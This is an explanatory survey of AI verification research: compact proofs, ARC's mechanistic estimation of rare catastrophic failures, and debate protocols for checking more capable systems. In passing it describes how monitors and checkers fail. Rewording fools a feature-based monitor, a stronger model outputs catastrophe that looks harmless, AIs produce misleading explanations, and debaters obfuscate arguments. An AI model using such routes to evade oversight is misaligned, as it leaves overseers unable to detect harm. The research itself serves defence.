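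### The Max-of-K experiment

Gross and colleagues tested the method on Max-of-K, a task in which a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They mainly used K = 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. K = 20 would give about 10³⁶, too many to check one by one. The networks were very simple transformers, with one layer, one attention head and no ReLU units. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. Another 604 networks covered other values of K.

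An attention head gives each position in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average of what the positions contain. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, which raises their scores in the output. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the output have little effect.

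The team's "cubic" proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, needs only part of this explanation. Because the head computes a weighted average, a mixture of small numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For example, suppose the network is right on every sequence that ends in 7, has 41 as its maximum and contains only 7, 12 and 41. Suppose it is also right on all such sequences with 30 in place of 12. Then it must be right on the input 12, 30, 41, 7. The verifier therefore has to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers.

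Shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the maximum as a single case and assume the worst possible values for them. They also have to bound sums without checking every combination of terms, and knowing how the network works can make these bounds much tighter. Suppose one part of a network adds −y to a score and another adds y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding the two parts separately gives a lower bound of −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can regroup the sum so that y cancels, which gives a lower bound of −0.1.

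| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without regrouping | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The last column shows the estimated number of free parameters that remain if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer parameters unexplained but gave weaker bounds. The cubic proof's bound is less than five percentage points below the brute-force bound, and the proof takes about four million times less computation.

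The accuracy of the explanation mattered as well as its simplicity. Some strategies replace the full table of attention scores with a simplified one, in which a score depends only on the number being attended to. This pattern dominated the table in every network, but more strongly in some than in others. The bounds tended to be tighter where it was stronger, even though the proofs were equally long. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the strength of the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

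The proof for the copying step was hard to shorten because Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do so. Their verifiers therefore still had to multiply out the matrices involved.

### Why small errors ruin a bound

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. The unexplained part looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, and 10,000 unexplained terms each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically change the lead by about 1 point, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that bounds each term separately must allow for all of them to reduce the lead, by 100 points in total. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason.

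Worst-case errors can also grow from one calculation to the next, like the boxes in reachability analysis. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a single layer. Their simplified table of attention scores was a good approximation to the real one, which is a product of several matrices. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. Multiplying the matrices would have given them the actual error, but they were simplifying to avoid that computation.

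They call these leftovers structureless errors, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't accumulate. In that case, studying the network for longer would not produce a shorter proof.

### Adding ReLU layers

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a layer of 512 ReLU units. Their network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had identified patterns in the layer's inputs and outputs, but could confirm what it did in between only by running it on every input.

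Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The integral runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. Because the curve's slope is limited, a verifier can bound the total error from the positions and widths of the rectangles, without running the network on any input.

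For the main network, the verifier proved that the error was at most 48–70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3–5%. The bound is loose because rectangles that are too wide in some places partly offset gaps in others, and the team had no efficient way to calculate this effect. The result also bounds only the error in one layer's calculation, not the network's accuracy.

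Wu and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for networks with a ReLU layer. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 pairs to get right. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and treats all pairs alike, so a single run is enough to check it. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right.

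This proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. It proved nothing for roughly half the networks. The team inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked units it requires.

### What a proof adds to other evidence

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network's behaviour by removing or altering the parts it treats as unimportant and checking whether the behaviour persists. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a stricter version of this test, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would disrupt the behaviour most.

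The rearrangement task shows why the difference matters. Two earlier groups had studied networks for this task and published conflicting explanations. One group supported its explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. When they turned the same explanation into a verifier, the accuracy it could guarantee was 0% for every network.

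A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, however. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier account describes real properties of individual units, and say that their verifier's bound may be lower than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a proof takes skill, so a weak bound may be the fault of the proof rather than the explanation. A tight bound is much better evidence, provided the proof also takes little compute, since brute force gives a tight bound without any explanation.

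In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability using standards from the philosophy of science. They favour compact proofs because these measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that compact proofs could also be useful in automated research, because an AI system rewarded for plausible explanations might learn to produce misleading ones, whereas the length and tightness of a proof are hard to fake.

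A bound on average accuracy does not rule out rare disasters, and neither do the bounds on averages in learning theory. The cubic proof does not cover 4.7% of inputs, which is almost 800,000 sequences. Gross told Filan that the same strategy can address the worst case, because it already divides the inputs into groups and bounds the worst result in each. But he warned that the bounds might be much weaker.

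### Attempts on language models

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a procedure that could in principle work for any model. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers at once as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something that people can recognise. The proof follows the error of this description through the model:

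ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_{l−1} + e_l.

Here ε_l is the bound on the error after layer l, K_l is the most the layer can magnify an earlier error, and e_l is the new error the layer adds. Part of this new error arises because the explanation treats features separately, although they interact inside the layer.

The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model. Retraining the crosscoder to reduce interactions helped. When only the strongest feature was kept at each unit, the original crosscoder retained 10% of its performance in a middle layer, and a retrained one retained 63%. Even a tight bound for the whole model would cover only its loss on the training data, and a bound for new text would need a separate argument.

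*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether such feature descriptions stay accurate when the input changes. In one example, the active features for a request indicate that someone wants to culture a pathogen. After a minor rewording, they indicate workplace culture instead, so a monitor that relied on them would let the request through. Across five families of language models, replacing one word with a synonym often changed many of the 20 strongest features. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. One model's predicted next word changed for 21% of these rewordings.

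Ladner and Althoff then used a neural network verifier to bound the difference between a layer's real activity and the description. In GPT-2, the bounds were looser in later layers. The largest errors that attacks could find also grew in those layers, so the verifier was not the only cause of the looser bounds. Retraining the description of one layer reduced the proved error bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest under every allowed change.

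These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The verifier cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build each layer's set from the activity that sample inputs produce there. A reworded sentence that is not in the sample could produce activity outside that set. Other researchers use verifiers to find circuits, small parts of a network that provably reproduce its behaviour for every input in a region. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that this work and compact proofs are still limited to small models.

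### Could an explanation of a large model be complete enough?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the Max-of-K project, thinks that proofs are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose researchers find that one unit detects curves and passes the result to another. To prove that the second unit responds to curves, they must also show that no other part of the network cancels the signal. Proving that structure is absent is hard. The digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often.

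Gross is more hopeful. He told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, and he suggested changing the networks. Further training might suppress noise that does nothing useful, but it cannot simply remove noise from circuits that matter elsewhere. For example, a network might represent a million features as directions that barely overlap. Checking this means comparing about 500 billion pairs if the directions are random, but a short argument might cover every pair if they follow a systematic pattern.

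The results on language models only partly support this plan. Both retraining experiments changed only the description of the model, so they do not show that a capable model can be made easy to explain without losing performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and others that addresses this question more directly, on fine-tuning networks to match their explanations. They consider informative proofs for much larger models an open problem. ARC instead proposes to stop requiring proof and estimate the effect of the noise, assuming the noise has no structure unless someone finds some.

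## Can the probability of rare failures be estimated from a network's weights?

ARC's proposal is aimed at failures too rare to appear in any test. Let D be a probability distribution over the inputs x that a model M will receive, and let C be a catastrophe detector, a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is then the average

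E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which researchers can learn more from the weights than from any test. Suppose they look inside C and find that it returns 1 only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds with probability one in a million, and the structure of M and D shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes roughly three million runs in total.

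The saving depends entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated, except where someone has pointed out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this default the presumption of independence and asked in 2022 whether a general formal theory of it was possible.

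For example, suppose three switches are each on half the time, independently. A lamp lights if switches 1 and 2 are both on and switches 2 and 3 are both on. Each pair is on a quarter of the time, so the default estimate of the probability that the lamp lights is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both pairs include switch 2, so the lamp lights exactly when all three switches are on, and an argument that accounts for this gives the correct probability of 1/8. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a newly noticed connection, such as the shared switch.

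ARC now calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no formal definition, but roughly means that the estimate is deduced from the network's structure, not generalised from examples. Suppose a network reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and everything known about its structure suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the structure suggests that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation why, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

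### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network architecture there is an estimator G that does at least as well as sampling. G receives the weights θ, an explanation π of the network's structure, a context c and an error tolerance ε. The explanation can be at most about as long as the weights. For any weights, some explanation must exist with which G

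- takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- has an average squared error, over random contexts, of at most ε² times the average variance of the output,

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]; and

- is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs already meets the time limit and the error bound. The problem is therefore hard only because the method must be "mechanistic". That term is undefined, though ARC considers its intuitions about it firm enough to guide research.

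If there were only one average to estimate, π could contain it and G could copy it. To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into two parts, a context c and the rest, x, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. A 100-bit context gives about 10³⁰ averages, far too many for π to list, so π has to contain information that helps with all of them.

Suppose the default estimate for a circuit with 100 input bits is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. ARC argues that deduction should be able to keep up, because so large a gap must have a reason. Different parts of the circuit might share inputs, like the two pairs of switches, and π can identify the shared inputs. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Then π can list the ten bits, and G can use its time to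 check the combinations. This is an intuition, and nobody has proved that every gap has a reason of this sort.

An estimator that only matched sampling's accuracy would not be enough for rare failures. If an event has a small probability p, the variance of a single run is about p, so the bound for a budget of N runs permits a typical error of √(p/N). With p = 10⁻¹⁸ and a million runs, that error is 10⁻¹², a million times p. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

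ARC also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does better than sampling by a logarithmic factor. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report finding estimators with this speed-up for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. They also report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not settle whether the matching sampling principle is true.

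An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so in the "train and explain" version of the principle, an algorithm constructs the explanation alongside training. It has access to the same random choices and takes at most a constant factor more time than training does. Even if this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider it well worth it to avoid catastrophe. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only G has to use it.

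G also does not have to check the explanation, so a wrong one can lead to a false result, which cannot happen with a compact proof. ARC accepts this because the principle, if true, would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the idea to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks are untrained and their weights are random. Each input is a list of n independent numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), where n is also the width of every layer. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over all such inputs.

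Their method, cumulant propagation, does this without running the network on any input. It summarizes the distribution of activity with cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

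A version that stops at second order tracks a list of means μ and a table of covariances Σ:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes μ to Wμ and Σ to WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU layer, the method treats the number entering each unit as Gaussian, and calculates the mean and variance of what comes out. It multiplies the covariance of two units by the probability that each of them is on.
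4. After the last layer, μ is the estimate.

If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output has a mean of σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, and a variance of about 0.34σ².

The two-unit network from the verification example shows how errors arise. It computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the output is max(0, h₁ − h₂). Before the first ReLU layer, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 0. After it, h₁ and h₂ each have mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Their difference has mean 0 and variance 1.36, so treating it as Gaussian gives an estimated mean output of 0.40 × √1.36, or about 0.47.

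The true average is 0.40. The estimate is too high because h₁ − h₂ is not Gaussian. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both units are off. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of such terms, and the sum is much closer to a Gaussian. Higher-order cumulants correct for most of the remaining difference. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

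But the tables grow quickly. For 256 units, the third-order table has about 17 million entries and the fourth-order table about 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues found a factorised form of these tables that reduces the work by a factor of about n. They also had to separately treat terms in which the same unit appears more than once, because such terms do not become small in a wide network. When they removed this separate treatment, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

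### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n, cumulant propagation can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², whereas sampling needs time of order n²/ε². This n-fold speedup holds when ε² is at most about 1/n². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other functions. It covers the average error over random weights in the limit of large width, so it does not bound the error for any particular network.

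The experiments used ReLU networks of practical size. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The code is not optimised and often takes longer to run than sampling.

The method's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate in deeper networks. At the same width, the gain was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The error of sampling does not grow with depth.

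They also tested low-probability estimation, the task that matters most for safety. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a unit's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. With the compute needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

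The estimates are differentiable, so a developer could train a network to reduce them. An event that happens once in a billion inputs may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the network doesn't learn to avoid it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could make the event less likely without an example of it. So far, Wu and colleagues have only used mechanistic estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

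### Trained networks

The method works for random weights because they leave few important patterns among the units beyond means and covariances. Training can create such patterns. For example, suppose three signals are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, any two are independent, and the product of all three is always +1. All three are +1 with probability 1/4, but an estimate from means and covariances would give 1/8. A network can contain patterns like this among any number of units, and tracking all of them would take far too much computation.

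The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the explanation after each step of training and identifies which higher-order patterns the estimator must now track. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights.

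The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows that this research is still far from its goal. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Much cheaper than sampling |
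| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into a few regions and computes a linear function in each. ARC checked the regions one by one and calculated the error rate with a small number of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also applies a stricter test, surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained, and compares the total with how much selection training applied to the weights. The explanation of the smallest network uses about 40 bits, 22 of which come from two pairs of coefficients that agree to within about one part in 2,000. Training probably had to select for that agreement, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

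Checking regions fails for the 432-parameter network because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC worked out what several of the network's 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's units are densely connected and remain unexplained, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network, which is millions of times smaller than a language model, a major research breakthrough.

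### The 2026 estimation contest

Even the base case is incomplete, because the method breaks down in deep networks. In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the method. Contestants wrote programs that estimate the average activity of random ReLU networks within a fixed compute budget. They could use any approach, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

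In the first main phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks in that phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64.

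In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help survey the methods that teams published. The original version of the census reports that in these networks, estimates from means and covariances alone had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Adding third-order cumulants did little to close the gap, because their gain fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. Leading published entries instead ran the networks on tens of thousands of inputs spaced to cover the possible directions more evenly than random ones.

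One team found a way to approximate fourth-order cumulants with less compute. At 32 layers, the error was 77% lower than with the third-order method, but still about eight times the error from using carefully spaced inputs. The team had more success using a mechanistic estimate of the activity in layer 9 to correct a sampled average, which reduced the final error by 18%.

These results count against the expectation that mechanistic methods would soon outperform sampling on deep random networks. They are less informative about rare failures, because the contest scored only average activity. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, mechanistic methods had the greatest advantage over sampling for rare events.

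### What an unproved estimate is worth

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the parts would work together for a powerful AI system. Developers would monitor training for new structure, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. They would not need any examples of the model behaving catastrophically.

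A high estimate would be useful even without a proof, because it would give developers a reason to look for the failure. They could then confirm the failure by finding an input that causes it. A low estimate is harder to confirm. Wu and colleagues checked their estimates of average outputs against 17 billion sampled runs, but nobody could feasibly sample enough runs to check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

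Confidence in a low estimate can therefore be no greater than confidence in the explanation behind it. Suppose someone accepts the argument about the three independent conditions, but allows a 1% chance that it is wrong because a common cause makes all three occur together. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about 1% of one in a million, or 10⁻⁸. That is ten billion times the estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

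Training against the estimate may also favour networks whose danger the estimator underestimates over networks that are safe. The train-and-explain version of the principle is meant to cover even training algorithms that search for unusual weights, because the explaining algorithm can observe the search. But this version is still a conjecture, and even if it is true, its error bound is an average over training runs, so it would allow a large error in a rare run.

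The estimate also requires a formal description of the inputs. The experiments use Gaussian inputs, which have a simple formula, but there is no such formula for the requests and documents a deployed system receives. *Competing with sampling* suggests using a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and treating it as part of the network under study. The estimate would then apply only to inputs the generative model produces. Wu and colleagues list distributions known only through examples as an open problem.

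Some dangerous inputs may be impossible to produce in advance. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No test can include those factors today, although anyone who was given them could check them by multiplying. ARC wants to be able to remove such behaviour through training, so its input distributions must include inputs that nobody knows how to generate.

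Finally, the estimate can be no more accurate than the catastrophe detector. ARC suggests building the detector from a group of AI models that investigate each output for anything suspicious. A model more capable than the detector might produce a catastrophic output that looks harmless, and even a perfect estimate of E[C(M(x))] would then understate the probability of catastrophe. ARC plans to explain why the detector normally returns 0 during training, and to raise an alarm whenever it returns 0 for a different reason. This would require explaining both the model and the detector, and ARC does not yet have an explanation that matches sampling for a trained network with 432 parameters.

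## Can a limited checker verify a more capable system?

ARC's catastrophe detector could fail if the model it inspects is more capable than the detector. Complexity theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s and found that a weak checker can often verify the claims of a far more powerful system by asking it questions. But cryptographers have proved that no efficient checker can detect some kinds of hidden behaviour.

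### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little computing power that a statement is true. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. The exchange must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It must also be sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with small probability.

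Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of being right every time is about one in a million. So if she makes no mistakes, he can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

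The sumcheck protocol does something similar for calculations. Suppose a prover claims to know how many settings of 100 switches satisfy a logical formula. Trying every setting would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The verifier instead turns the formula into a polynomial g, writing "not x" as 1 − x and "x and y" as xy, so that the count is the sum of g over all settings of 0s and 1s. Then:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X), which should be the sum of g over all the other switches when the first has the value X.
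2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed count.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, gives the first switch that value, and asks the prover to show in the same way that the remaining sum is s(r).

After 100 rounds every switch has a value, and the verifier can calculate g directly. If the claimed count was false, the prover had to send a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so s(r) is almost certainly also false, and the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. If g has degree 3 in each switch and the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁷.

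Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long they take) has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts.

The method needs a formula because the verifier has to evaluate g at values such as 17, even though a real switch is only ever 0 or 1. A person can say whether a plan is acceptable, but nobody has a formula for that judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for calculations that consult a black box such as a human rater. A weak verifier can still check such calculations if two provers compete.

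### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her number is wrong. They then repeat this for the half he chose.

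| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice now has to claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 9. The judge only adds small numbers and checks whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, 1,000 halvings would be enough.

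The same approach works for all of PSPACE, because every yes-or-no question in that class has the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question and H is a test that runs in polynomial time. The formula means that Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on, until H gives 1. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does. If it is no, Bob can. The judge only has to run H once, at the end. Irving and colleagues conclude that with optimal play, debates of polynomial length give the right answer to every question in PSPACE. A judge who checks a single system's answer without a debate can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

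Optimal play is a demanding assumption, because in the example with 1,000-bit numbers an honest debater would have to count the primes among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers. The judge must also apply H without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that whether debate works with real people and models is an empirical question. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose the pixels.

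### Debaters with limited computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to polynomial time. The task is a series of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole calculation. The other, Bob, names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements regardless of T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation, because a calculation is correct exactly when every step is correct.

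The theorem requires an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and debaters that can accurately predict human judgements. It also assumes that those judgements are correct and never vary.

A second theorem allows people to disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and she leaves out a study because she thinks a rater would find a serious flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters and compares the fraction who find a serious flaw with 3/4. Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long calculation, so the theorem assumes that if no probability changes by more than p, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kp. The number of judgements needed from raters then grows in proportion to K² but does not depend on T, the length of the calculation.

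However, the constant factor is very large. With K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. A version checked in the proof language Lean has different constants.

The judge may not have to read much of a debate to decide it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a circuit with a billion logic gates can answer the question. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 30 bits that name the gate and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, 33 bits in all. But a person may need hours to judge a step in a legal or scientific argument, even if it takes few bits to identify.

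### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In these protocols, Alice has to write out her whole argument, which becomes impractical when the argument is very long. If she states only the main claims and expands the ones Bob questions, she can exploit the obfuscated-arguments problem, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) attributes to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano.

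Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows that one of these claims is false. But he would have to factor x to find out which one, and that could take far too long. If he guesses, he will probably choose a range where Alice is right, and lose.

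Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question and divides her argument into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the final claim.

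If Alice correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, her reward is proportional to his error. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. If Alice does not know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's error is only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error is about one percentage point.

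An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A proof that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong has a ρ of 100.

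The protection against a dishonest Alice needs neither condition. For each of her strategies, some Bob using somewhat more computation can limit her average reward. Unstable arguments therefore tend to lose even when they are correct. If Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice's best strategy is to answer almost all questions correctly, provided that stable arguments exist for nearly all of them.

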